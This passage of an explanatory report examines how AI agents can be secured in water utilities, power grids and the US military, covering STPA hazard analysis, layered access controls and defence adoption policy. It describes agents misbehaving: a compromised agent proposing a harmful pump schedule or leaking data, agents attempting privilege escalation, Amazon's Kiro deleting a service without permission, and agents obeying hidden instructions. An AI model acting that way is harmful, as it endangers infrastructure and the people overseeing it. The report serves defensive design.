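The ban on emerging technologies was stricter than the joint guide, which allows agents for low-risk tasks before anyone has settled how to assess them. But DoD also required its networks to let permitted mobile code through when official business needed it, so security staff couldn't block all mobile code.

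DoD's *Cybersecurity* (2014), which the department's library still lists, incorporated and cancelled the 2006 instruction. SP 800-53 has a control for mobile code, SC-18, which requires organisations to define acceptable mobile code and to authorise and monitor its use. A military unit can therefore use the old categories as a model, but it can't cite the instruction as authority for banning an agent.

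### When every part works

The joint guide says that analysing components separately is not enough, because security risks often come from the way components interact. It recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for accidents in which no part breaks but the system does something dangerous.

An STPA team first identifies the losses it wants to prevent and the conditions, called hazards, that could lead to them. It then draws the system as a set of controllers that issue commands and receive feedback. For each command, the team asks when giving or withholding that command would be unsafe. Finally, it works out how each unsafe case could arise and adds constraints to prevent it.

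Suppose the water company eventually allows its patch-installing agent to update the server that sends repair crews to burst pipes. The loss is a street flooding because crews arrive late. The hazard is the dispatch server being unavailable when crews need it. The IT manager gives the agent its goal, the agent sends commands to the server, and the server reports its software version and whether it is running properly.

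The team examines one command, "restart the dispatch server", in the four ways that STPA prescribes:

| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't give it when needed | An urgent patch stays inactive and an attacker exploits the weakness |
| The agent gives it when it is dangerous | The server restarts while crews are dealing with a burst main |
| The agent gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The server restarts before the backup server has taken over |
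| It stops too soon or continues too long | The restart process hangs and the server stays offline until morning |

In the second row, the manager has told the agent to finish all updates by morning, and the calendar lists 2 a.m. as a maintenance period. At 1:40 a water main bursts. The dispatch server correctly reports that it is healthy, but its report doesn't include the number of crews using it. The agent concludes that a restart is safe and sends the command.

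Every supply-chain check could pass in this case. The patch is genuine, the SBOM is complete, the harness is unmodified and the restart tool is on the allowlist. The agent also has permission to restart the server. The accident happens because the agent is wrong about the situation and nothing in its feedback corrects the error.

The team's first constraint might be that nobody, including the agent, may restart the server while an emergency job is open. A gateway outside the agent enforces this by checking the number of open jobs in the dispatch system, without relying on the agent's own account. It refuses the restart if the number is above zero or the dispatch system doesn't respond.

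The new rule creates another hazard, so the team has to repeat the analysis. If someone forgets to close a job, the gateway will block every restart and the server will never finish its updates. The team could have the gateway alert a manager after it blocks three restarts. The manager could then close the old job or switch crews to the backup server before allowing the restart.

STPA's security extension, STPA-Sec, covers deliberate attacks. The team asks how someone could cause the same unsafe restart on purpose, perhaps by marking open jobs as finished so that the gateway receives a false count of zero. The team could then add a constraint that only the crew leader or a dispatcher may close an emergency job. The agencies also recommend a related method, Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), for investigating past incidents.

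STPA is slow and depends on what the team can imagine. An agent with 15 possible commands gives 15 × 4 = 60 cases to consider, plus 15 × 14 = 210 ordered pairs if the order of two different commands matters. An agent with command-line access has no fixed list of commands. STPA doesn't estimate how likely a scenario is, so the company still has to decide which ones to spend money on.

The analysis therefore works best on an agent with few tools and only a few actions that could do serious damage. The water company could analyse restarts and deletions thoroughly and use ordinary checks for reading version numbers. It would need to review the analysis whenever the agent got a new tool, but a new model would matter less, because the gateway's rule about open jobs applies to restarts whichever model the agent uses.

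## AI agents in industrial control systems

The dispatch server only directs repair crews, whereas an agent that makes a mistake on the operational technology (OT) that runs the pumps could burst a pipe. Several controls that suit agents in an office also work less well in a plant, for reasons mostly unrelated to AI.

### What changes when software moves equipment

In a plant, physical safety comes first, and refusing a doubtful request can be dangerous because an operator who can't log in during an emergency can't stop a pump. Office security often puts confidentiality first, so refusing makes sense there.

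Industrial control systems also have strict time limits. A protective relay on a power line has to detect a short circuit and trip a breaker within a fraction of a second. A large language model may take several seconds to answer, by which time the transformer may have burned out.

Many control devices can't verify who sent a command. Control equipment often stays in service for decades, and CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with the FBI and the Departments of War, Energy and State, warns that most OT networks run without authentication or encryption. A controller on such a network may execute any correctly formed command, whether it comes from an engineer, an agent or an intruder. The identity check that the joint guide recommends for every privileged call therefore has to happen before the command reaches the device.

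Physical damage is also hard to undo, for example when an agent shuts a valve too quickly and the pressure surge cracks a pipe. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz et al., 2026) adds that errors can build up as an agent repeatedly observes, decides and acts. An agent that misjudges one tank's level may base the next ten pump commands on that mistake.

Even shutting down an agent in an emergency is harder in a plant. CISA and its co-authors warn that aggressive network isolation can disrupt critical processes and cause safety incidents. They want security teams to work out with operators which functions can continue in isolation, and for how long. If a pumping station relied on an agent's instructions, something else would have to take over as soon as someone disconnected the agent.

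### The agencies' principles for AI in plants

The joint guide refers readers with such equipment to CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Nine agencies from seven countries issued this voluntary guidance in December 2025. It has four principles:

1. **Understand AI.** Staff should learn how it fails and check its output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses.
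2. **Consider whether the plant needs it.** An established tool may do the job with less complexity.
3. **Set up governance and testing.** Operators should test the system on dedicated equipment, then on realistic systems outside production, before it goes near a live process.
4. **Build in oversight and failsafes.** If the AI's output falls below a set standard, the plant should return to conventional automation or manual control.

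The agencies say that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because it can invent plausible but false information. They don't ban other active control by AI without a human in the loop, but they advise operators to limit it and warn that problems can escalate before anyone notices. A plant could perhaps still follow the principles if it let an agent adjust pump speeds within narrow limits to save electricity, but hardly if it let the agent decide when a tank is about to overflow.

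The agencies also prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI, so the AI needs no permanent connection into the plant. Their worked example is a system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. It aims to cut downtime by 25%, and its data collection may not push network use above 80% of capacity. The only risk they list is replacing equipment too early. A plant would also have to consider missed failures, especially if its engineers had stopped doing their own inspections.

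False alarms are another concern because they distract operators. Suppose a utility monitors 500 pumps, of which five develop a fault in a given month. A model that detects four of the five but also raises a false alarm for 5% of the healthy pumps will produce about 29 alarms, only four of them real. The agencies want operators to compare the false alarm rate with how often real faults occur, because even a 5% rate can make most alarms false when faults are rare.

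Vendors are building AI into industrial devices, so operators will acquire some AI without buying it separately. Some of these devices may need an internet connection to work. The agencies advise operators to negotiate contracts that specify the AI features and let the operator switch them off.

### Zero trust for devices that can't check identity

The American guide adapts zero trust to this older equipment. It describes a blanket application of office-style zero trust in a plant as "neither reasonable nor feasible". It strongly recommends a jump host, a hardened computer that is the only entry point for remote access. The jump host can require a password and a second factor even if the controllers behind it don't support them. It could also check an agent's certificate and record its session, as long as there is no other route to the controllers.

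Some equipment allows finer limits. The paper describes setting separate read and write permissions for individual data points in a controller, so an agent could read a tank's level without being able to change a pump's speed. It also recommends separating safety systems from ordinary controls, so that an agent that gained control of a pump could not disable the switch that stops it.

Other recommendations in the guidance are the opposite of usual practice in office IT. It calls for emergency accounts that let operators bypass the normal restrictions, with strict auditing. It generally recommends digital signatures over full encryption, because an expired certificate need not stop a process if messages remain readable. It also calls for engineering and safety reviews before any configuration change, which would make it difficult to replace an agent's model every few months.

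Plant networks are easier to monitor because they change little. If a controller has communicated with the same three computers for years, a fourth is easy to notice. A hijacked agent that sends valid commands over its usual connection is harder to detect. Rules based on the physical process can help, for example by raising an alarm whenever a pump starts against a closed valve.

### Where an agent may sit

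IEC 62443, a family of international standards for securing industrial control systems, divides a plant into zones and conduits. The International Society of Automation (ISA) describes a zone as a group of assets that belong together and have similar security requirements, such as a production line. A conduit is the communication between zones, where the company applies its security policy. Each zone gets a security level based on risk, according to OT Security Notes (2026), a set of course notes.

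Many companies draw their zones with the help of the Purdue model, which ranks systems by their distance from the physical process. The agencies' principles give examples of AI at each level. In this table, the last column is a judgement based on their advice:

| Level | At a water utility | The agencies' examples of AI | Place for a language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, pumps and valves | Supplying data to train models | None |
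| 1: local controllers | The controller for each pump | Small predictive models, such as for balancing loads | None |
| 2: local supervision | Operators' screens at one station | Detecting early signs of equipment faults | None, though a screen may show its proposals |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Operating records for all stations | Predicting maintenance and advising operators | Advice only, and hard to justify |
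| 4 and 5: business networks | Office systems | Agents for business processes, analysis of exported plant data | Yes, working on copied data |

The agencies describe where companies typically use each kind of AI, so their examples don't rule out using an agent at level 2. But the lower the level at which an agent operates, the less time people have to catch its mistakes.

Scott Reynolds, a past president of ISA, told Food Engineering that a plant following the standards should have "little risk from embedded AI". He has a point about unexpected connections, since a well-configured conduit will block a new AI feature that tries to contact its maker's server. *How to Secure AI Agent Access to Operational Technology*, from the security vendor Zentera, similarly argues that an agent's access path is a connection into OT like any other, so existing advice on such connections applies unchanged.

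Neither argument covers bad advice sent over a permitted connection. If the plant accepts a pump schedule from an agent every night, the conduit can check the file's source and format, but somebody still has to check whether the schedule would empty the tank.

### Read-only agents under a person's authority

*Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe et al., 2026) presents a detailed design by Microsoft engineers for separating an agent's advice from the action taken on it. The paper describes agents that help run network equipment in hundreds of a cloud provider's data centres. A router failure can't cause a flood, as a failure in an industrial plant might, but one bad configuration can cause a regional outage.

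The design distinguishes four types of actor. Human operators can read and change systems, with extra checks for risky changes. Services are conventional programs with limited rights. Playbooks are fixed sequences of steps that people have written, reviewed and tested, and they too can make limited changes. AI agents can read core systems and network devices but not change them. If an agent works out how to fix a fault, it has to request a playbook to apply the fix.

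An agent also has no independent authority. Each request carries the identity of the person it is working for, its own identity and the circumstances of the task. Its effective access is the overlap of all three:

access = person's rights ∩ agent's rights ∩ what the task allows

An agent with read-only access can't start pumps, even for an operator who is allowed to start them. If a trainee with no access to a station uses the same agent, it can't read that station's data for them.

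Each request then passes through five layers, any of which can refuse it. A water utility could use the same structure:

| Layer | Example from Malik and colleagues | Equivalent at a water utility |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Require membership of a security group | Require membership of the control-room staff |
| Tool | Allow the network map but not the device connection | Allow the copied data but not the control system |
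| Function | Allow reading device details but not changing settings | Allow reading tank levels but not setting pump speeds |
| Parameter | Block names that begin with "prod" | Allow only the northern district's tanks |
| Context | Allow only during an incident, for at most 10 devices | Allow only during the operator's shift |

Malik and colleagues report eight months of use with more than 20 agents and about 450 agent operations a day. They recorded no unauthorised changes, and the system blocked all 47 detected attempts to gain extra privileges. It also refused 0.3% of legitimate operations, and its checks took 3.2 milliseconds on average. The agents regularly tried to use tools outside their scope because they hallucinated abilities, so the limits were needed even without an attacker.

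These results are encouraging but limited. The engineers evaluated their own system, and an attempt that succeeded unnoticed would not be among the 47. The count of zero unauthorised changes covers only changes that the policy prohibits, so it would not include a permitted playbook run at the wrong moment. The agents are also not entirely read-only, because the access rules let them write to some monitoring and corporate systems, where a hijacked agent could perhaps plant false information for operators to act on.

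The engineers also acknowledge that an agent can work only while the person it represents has an active session, which is awkward when faults occur at night. They also note that rules that match text patterns can't capture every meaning, and that the design doesn't fully solve the problem of one agent trusting another's output.

### An agent that proposes a pump schedule

A water utility could apply these ideas to a tank that three pumps fill. The agent's task is to choose pumping hours that keep the tank full enough and use cheap electricity. The process might work like this:

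1. The plant sends tank levels, flows and pump status through a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction. The agent reads the copy on the business network.
2. The agent proposes which pumps should run in each of the next 24 hours. With three pumps, that is 72 on-or-off values.
3. The proposal can't go back through the diode, so the utility builds a second, very narrow conduit. It accepts exactly 72 on-or-off values and nothing else.
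4. A tested, deterministic program inside the plant calculates the tank's level for every hour. It takes the current level from the plant and uses its own forecast of demand, so the agent can't supply false figures.
5. If the levels stay within limits, an operator compares the proposal with the usual schedule and accepts or refuses it.
6. The program runs the accepted schedule. If there isn't one, it runs the usual schedule. A separate float switch stops the pumps if the tank is nearly full, whatever the schedule says.

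The calculation in step 4 is simple. If h is the water level, q the volume pumped in an hour, d the volume customers use in that hour and A the tank's floor area, the next hour's level is

h(next) = h + (q − d) / A

Suppose the tank has a floor area of 500 square metres and must hold between 2 and 5 metres of water. One pump delivers 450 cubic metres an hour. Customers use 200 cubic metres an hour until 5 a.m. and 600 after that. The tank starts at 2.5 metres at midnight, and the agent proposes running one pump until 4 a.m., followed by a break. The length of the break decides whether the schedule passes:

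| Time | Break until 5 a.m. | Break until 6 a.m. | Break until 7 a.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 a.m. | 4.5 m | 4.5 m | 4.5 m |
| 5 a.m. | 4.1 m | 4.1 m | 4.1 m |
| 6 a.m. | 3.8 m | 2.9 m | 2.9 m |
| 7 a.m. | 3.5 m | 2.6 m | 1.7 m |
| Result | Passes | Passes | Fails |

A compromised agent can't start a pump or get the program to accept the third schedule, but it can propose the second and describe it as a way to save money. If the operator approved it, the tank would hold only 300 cubic metres above the minimum at 7 a.m., compared with 750 under the first schedule. If a power cut then stopped the pumps, the tank would reach its minimum in 30 minutes instead of 75, which would help an attacker who planned to cut the power.

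The utility could require at least 3 metres before the morning peak, which would block the second schedule. Each such rule removes some of the savings that justified the agent. The engineers also have to anticipate other harmful schedules, such as switching pumps on and off every hour until they wear out.

The agent could also leak the readings it receives, which might reveal when the tank is usually low or when a large factory shuts down. The utility should therefore block outbound connections that the agent doesn't need. The agent could send so many poor proposals that the operator stops reading them. A limit of one proposal a day would prevent this.

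False sensor data would be more dangerous. If an attacker changes the tank's readings inside the plant, the agent, the program and the operator will all act on the same wrong number. The float switch will still work because it doesn't use that reading. Keeping such a device independent is probably more useful than adding a second AI model to check the agent.

### Binding rules for electricity

The principles are voluntary, but North America's main electricity grid has mandatory security rules. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) develops the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them for the United States. Reliamag's *NERC CIP Compliance Guide for Electric Utilities* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation per day. A commentator on Energy Central notes that almost all of these standards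 predate the widespread use of generative AI, so they neither permit nor forbid it.

The Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards for the electric grid already apply to AI through their access rules. In October 2026, staff at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) published lessons from that year's audits of several companies. *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, reports that auditors found AI tools increasingly embedded in environments the standards cover. The companies generally controlled the tools but managed the tools' access differently. FERC staff linked this to three requirements in CIP-004-7, which cover granting and removing access to important grid systems and to sensitive information about them.

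The staff report creates no new standard, and its examples are ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP*. An agent that can send commands to a grid control system should fall under the same CIP-004 access rules. They fit it awkwardly because CIP-004 is a personnel standard that also requires training and background checks, neither of which means much for software.

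Updates are a larger gap. CIP-010 requires utilities to track changes to a system's approved configuration, but a vendor can change a hosted model without altering anything in the recorded configuration. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* explains this problem and suggests reopening an approval whenever the model, permissions, connections or human approval points change. Changes to approval points are easy to miss because they may not involve new software. If a manager decides that operators no longer need to confirm each proposal, the agent moves from advising to operating.

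Many systems are also not subject to the stricter requirements. The standards rate systems as low, medium or high impact, and NERC (2026) found that most of the OT behind generation, transmission and balancing is now outside the medium and high categories. FERC's auditors found control centres that ran generation for several companies, each of which had rated its own systems low impact, although the combined systems met the medium criteria. FERC didn't attribute this to AI. A vendor whose agent managed 20 small solar farms could create the same problem, since one bad update would affect all 20.

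FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved 11 modified standards in March, and Ampyx Cyber's *The FERC Order and the Real Compliance Timeline* reports that in August FERC approved CIP-015-2, a standard for monitoring inside networks. Such monitoring could reveal an agent contacting a controller it has no reason to use, although neither change was about agents.

The CIP standards don't cover water utilities. WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025) shared the voluntary principles with the water sector the day after their release and warned that attackers increasingly target control systems.

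### The case for more autonomy

A small utility may have nobody in its control room at night and struggle to hire staff. An agent that could respond to faults by itself would be more useful there than one that has to wait for approval. Malik and colleagues' agents helped resolve more than 1,400 operational tasks without direct write access to devices, which suggests that a read-only agent can still save a lot of work. But their design requires an active human session, so it helps least when nobody is on duty.

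Relays and float switches already handle the faults that need a response within a second, and a language model would be slower and less predictable. This weakens the argument for using agents for their speed. An agent is more likely to help with faults that take people several minutes to diagnose.

Suppose a burst main loses 15 cubic metres of water a minute, and an operator normally takes 20 minutes to find the burst and choose which valves to close, by which time 300 cubic metres are lost. If an agent identifies the section in one minute and the operator confirms it in two more, the loss is 45 cubic metres. Letting the agent close the valves without confirmation would reduce it to 15. Most of the benefit therefore comes from faster diagnosis, and confirmation adds only 30 cubic metres to the loss. Confirmation also gives the operator a chance to notice if closing the valves the agent chose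 would cut off a hospital.

If the only operator is asleep at home and takes 40 minutes to respond, the utility would lose 615 cubic metres even with the agent's quick diagnosis, and waiting might flood houses. The utility could approve in advance a playbook that slowly closes one particular valve if two independent flow meters detect a burst. The agent could request the playbook, but the playbook itself would check the meters. Engineers would have to test each valve beforehand, so this works only for a few well-understood faults.

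More autonomy could also make the staff shortage worse. The agencies warn that operators who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand, which they would need if the agent failed. A utility could maintain those skills by running the plant without the agent one day a month. It would need enough trained people for that day, so it couldn't replace all of them with the agent.

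## How defence organisations apply the guidance

Like small water utilities, the US military wants AI agents partly because it is short of staff. Its leaders have also made fast adoption an official goal. That goal conflicts with advice from the NSA, a Defense Department agency that co-wrote the joint guide's recommendation to put containment ahead of efficiency.

### A strategy built on speed

Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy on 9 January 2026, almost four months before the joint guide appeared. In this memo, the Department of War (2026) commits itself to becoming an "AI-first" force and sets up seven "pace-setting projects". Three of them are especially relevant to agents:

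- **Agent Network** develops agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it.
- **Enterprise Agents** produces a playbook for building and deploying agents that do office work.
- **GenAI.mil** gives the department's three million civilian and military staff access to leading commercial models, with plans to cover every classification level.

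Hegseth tells the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". His orders therefore require vendors to be able to supply their latest models within 30 days of public release. An official who refuses a data request from CDAO, the military's AI office, has seven days to justify the refusal. A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Hegseth lists authorisations to operate and testing among the areas where he wants "blockers" removed. The joint guide is only advice, so a project leader wouldn't need a waiver to ignore it.

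The 30-day rule could improve security, because newer models may resist hidden instructions better. But they can also behave worse, as GPT-6 Astra did, and a unit that switches within 30 days has little time to discover this first. The memo requires new models to be available within that period but doesn't stop a unit from keeping an older one while it tests.

Hegseth also wants future funding to depend mainly on measures of usage and mission impact. A manager whose budget depends on usage has much more reason to build agents than to report that one misbehaved.

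### What the agents on GenAI.mil do

GenAI.mil opened in December 2025. In March 2026, the Pentagon added a Google tool that lets staff build an agent by describing the job in ordinary language. The tool began on unclassified networks, with classified and top-secret networks to follow, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026).

Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) quotes an official as saying that staff built more than 103,000 agents in less than five weeks, or roughly 3,000 a day. People were using them about 180,000 times a week, fewer than two uses per agent. Since a popular agent can account for thousands of uses, most of the others probably went unused.

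Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page sponsored by Google, which supplies the tool, gives a much higher total of more than half a million agents. Pentagon officials have publicly given a figure of 100,000, which Harper (2026) still cited in September in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*. The half million in that article refers to people who use the platform heavily, out of 1.7 million users. Half a million agents is possible given the early pace, but it remains a vendor's claim.

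Most known uses are modest. According to Breaking Defense, some of the most popular agents draft after-action reports and "staff estimates" of what an operation would need. Others describe images or analyse financial data and strategy documents. A person is supposed to review each draft. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave the example of a report to Congress that would take staff 200 hours without AI and takes five with it. Many of these agents are therefore closer to a chatbot with standing instructions than to the patch installer.

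This work mostly meets the "low-risk" part of the joint guide's rule, but it doesn't clearly meet the "non-sensitive" part. The platform is authorised for Impact Level 5, which covers non-public, sensitive unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). An agent that only drafts reports can't change a network but, like the water company's document summariser, it could still leak what it reads.

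At 3,000 new agents a day, nobody can assess each one properly, so the official authorisation has to rely on limits that the platform places on every agent. That can work well while agents can only read files and produce drafts, but each new connection to email or another system weakens this approach. Oversight also requires knowing who is responsible for each agent. ServiceNow's *Why the DOW’s 100,000 agents need an AI Control Tower* is an advertisement for software that tracks agents, but it raises a fair question about who owns them. Military staff change posts regularly, and an agent may keep its access after its builder has moved on.

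Staff shortages make careful review harder. Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, said the department had lost good people through a resignation programme while the conflict with Iran added work. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026), he described employees as "pressurized" to use the tools. Teams that use agents to save time on reports may not have time to check the output. By June, 50,000 people had signed up for training, about 4% of the 1.2 million users the platform had in April.

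### Agents on live military networks

Army Cyber Command is giving AI agents more responsibility. In April it set up Task Force Lexington, a team of nearly a dozen people led by a colonel, to build agents for jobs such as data engineering and network analysis. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that the task force has planned a cyber protection team made up entirely of agents. The agents first train and work in a sandbox, and people check and retrain them before letting them into the Army's part of the military network.

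This closely resembles the progressive deployment that the joint guide recommends. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said the agents are "only allowed to do so much", that his staff gradually reduce the guardrails, and that none of the agents had yet strayed. He did not specify a number of tasks or a threshold for giving an agent more freedom, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the process is.

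Eubank's staff treat each agent "just like a human operator", which is sensible for limiting access but less so for judging reliability. An analyst who has handled 100 alerts well will probably handle the next one well, but an agent with the same record may still follow the first hidden instruction it encounters, and every copy of it could make the same mistake.

The Pentagon is also exploring agents closer to combat. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) reports continuing concerns about the power and governance of such software. Suppose a tool produces ten options in five seconds and an officer needs four minutes to check each one. Checking them all takes 40 minutes, so the tool's speed helps mainly if the officer can safely reject most options quickly. Otherwise, pressure to act fast will shorten the review.

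### Rules for software, identity and contractors

The Pentagon's September instruction on AI-assisted software requires human approval for critical changes but also encourages the use of AI. Harper reports that officials call AI a "significant force multiplier". Each part of the department must assess the risks of each AI use, verify its performance before deployment and monitor it afterwards. Staff may not enter non-public code or network designs into outside AI services the department hasn't approved. For approved services, officials want contracts to guarantee that suppliers won't use government data or prompts to train models for others. A contractor whose programmers rely on a public coding assistant may therefore have to switch to an approved one.

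These rules cover how people build software with AI. Controlling what an agent does on a network depends more on identity systems, and the Pentagon's are old. In November, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the military's network, asked companies for a prototype replacement. *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security* (Mitchell, 2026) lists the faults the agency wants to fix: fragmented directories, a link between the services' systems that causes severe delays, and authorisation software that can't evaluate a user's attributes dynamically.

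The last fault matters most for agents, because the joint guide calls for a new decision on every privileged request. DISA has until September 2027, 18 months after staff began building agents on GenAI.mil, to provide an identity system for networks up to the secret level. The public part of DISA's request concerns the department's "users", and it is unclear how the new system would handle a large number of agents.

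The department also aims to reach its "target level" of zero trust by the end of the 2027 fiscal year. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who heads DISA, gave an example of how this could limit the blast radius. A corps commander could accept a risk within the corps's own part of the network, but any data moving to the wider secret network would first pass through a security check. *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization* (Harper, 2026) reports Stanton's warning that such a system is hard to run and that commands need trained people before they receive it.

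Congress added two AI security provisions to the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026. Section 1512 requires a department-wide policy on AI cyber security, covering threats such as prompt injection and model tampering. Section 1513 calls for a security framework for AI that the department acquires, and the department would apply it to suppliers through contract rules. The Barrier Removal Board can't waive these duties because they are in a statute, but their practical effect on a contractor depends on the clauses the department writes into its contracts.

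The January memo orders officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. A company might then have to prove that its model is secure while giving up the right to prohibit uses for which it thinks the model is unsafe.

### British and Australian defence

The UK Ministry of Defence issued its own directive, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in 2024. It covers AI from design to disposal and makes senior officers responsible for its use. The directive predates the spread of AI agents, so a project team would have to combine it with the National Cyber Security Centre's newer advice on privileges and sandboxes.

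In Australia, the directorate that led the joint guide is part of the defence portfolio. It also writes the Information Security Manual, which defence teams use, so they get their general security rules and their advice on agents from the same organisation.

Britain's planned Cyber Shield would use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. To fix weaknesses, the agents will need permission to change systems, so the project will have to go well beyond the work the joint guide considers suitable today.

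### Speed against caution

Pentagon officials argue that moving slowly is dangerous. Andrew Mapes, then a senior CDAO official, told a conference that the military faces a "race" and doesn't have the "luxury" of spending five to ten years on each new technology, Breaking Defense reports. His colleague Robert Malpass said he was on "team 'Go Fast'", but also praised the staff who test AI workflows for safety and reliability. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI chief has called "unilateral disarmament" the wrong answer to calls for slower AI development.

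The argument is strongest in cyber defence. Stanton says the department must automate changes to its networks and defend them "agentically", or it will fall behind attackers who use AI. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that automated hacking tools often do the most damage before defenders adapt. When tools such as Metasploit became widely available in the 2000s, attackers used them, but serious defenders also used them to test their own systems. Defenders who waited would have missed weaknesses that attackers could easily find.

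Those older tools are a limited precedent for autonomous agents. A defender could run Metasploit against a test network, read the results and decide what to fix, but an agent that applies fixes on its own can break the network it is protecting.

People who favour caution point to such failures. Breaking Defense recounts a reported case in which Kiro, an Amazon agent, chose to upgrade a service by deleting it and starting again. It didn't need human permission, and the outage lasted 13 hours. A similar outage on a military network could leave units without orders or supplies in the middle of an operation, even without an enemy attack.

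Stanton shares some of this concern. He asked his audience to imagine automating a configuration change on their current networks, and called the possible consequences "non-trivial". He thinks the military has to make its networks simpler and more uniform before it can safely automate them.

Britain's NCSC responds to the argument for speed in *One does not simply defend agentically*. It accepts that agents could help defenders but says defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers because their problems are different. Dave Chismon, who wrote the post, starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's remark that offensive problems are technical while defensive ones are "political". An attacker may need to know only whether an exploit works and how to avoid detection.

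A defender also needs other people's agreement to act. Suppose an agent finds a serious weakness in a logistics server. The security team wants to restart the server at once, but the supply officer needs it until a convoy leaves at six. Using a faster model would not resolve that conflict. The defender has more to lose if its agent crashes the server, because the convoy would be late, whereas an attacker might lose one way in.

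This weakens the case for giving agents broad access quickly, but defenders can agree now on which machines an agent may disconnect, who can overrule it and how to restore service. Without such agreements, a faster agent will either wait for people to decide or act without their decision.

### What evidence would decide between them

The public evidence for speed consists mostly of usage figures and anecdotes. Glassman told DefenseScoop that there won't necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for the efficiency gains. That may be acceptable for office work, but a commander deciding whether to let an agent change a live network needs better evidence.

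An exercise could provide some evidence on whether agents should act on their own. Attackers using AI would target identical copies of a military network. One group of defenders would work without agents, a second would have agents that only give advice, and a third would have agents that act on their own. Referees would measure how long each group took to contain an attack and how many working systems it disrupted by mistake. If advice alone provided most of the benefit, as in the water utility's burst-main example, there would be little reason to let agents act. If attackers regularly won while people were still approving requests, the case for autonomy would be much stronger.

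Commanders also need to know how often agents go wrong, and "none have strayed" is hard to interpret without a total. If an agent completes n independent tasks with no failures, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit on its failure rate at about 3/n, with 95% confidence. If monitoring detects only a fraction d of failures, the limit becomes 3/(n × d):

| Tasks with no detected failure | Limit if monitoring catches every failure | Limit if it catches half | Possible failures in the next 10,000 tasks |
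|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6% | 300 to 600 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 30 to 60 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 1 to 2 |

These are upper limits, so the true rates could be far lower. They also apply only if the new tasks resemble the old ones. Thousands of safely drafted reports provide almost no evidence of how an agent would behave when it can disconnect servers, and a month without incidents doesn't show how it would respond to an enemy who has learned to deceive it. The Army could make its claim much more convincing by publishing the number of tasks, the kinds of access involved and the results of planted attacks.

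### The dispute over Anthropic

The Pentagon's best-known judgement about AI risk concerns a company, Anthropic. In autumn 2025, while negotiating to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February 2026 to drop those as well. When it refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk.

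The Pentagon used two laws, so the dispute went to two courts. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, including those about the designation under the first law, section 3252. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's actions as unlawful retaliation for the company's criticism. It also records that the government conceded Claude is no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model.

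The appeals court in Washington reviewed the designation under the second law, a supply-chain security act. It declined to suspend that designation in April (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026) and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026) summarises the majority's view that weighing the risks of new technology is the Secretary's responsibility.

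On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed similar decisions before. The case was still open in November.

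Contractors have had to work out how they may still use Claude. In the California case, government lawyers said that the section 3252 designation didn't stop contractors from using Claude for work outside the department. They said it didn't even prohibit using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Those assurances covered only section 3252, so contractors can't assume they also apply to the designation under the second law.

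### Distrust of a supplier and distrust of an agent

The arguments in the case mix two concerns that call for different responses:

| | Distrust of the supplier | Distrust of the agent's behaviour |
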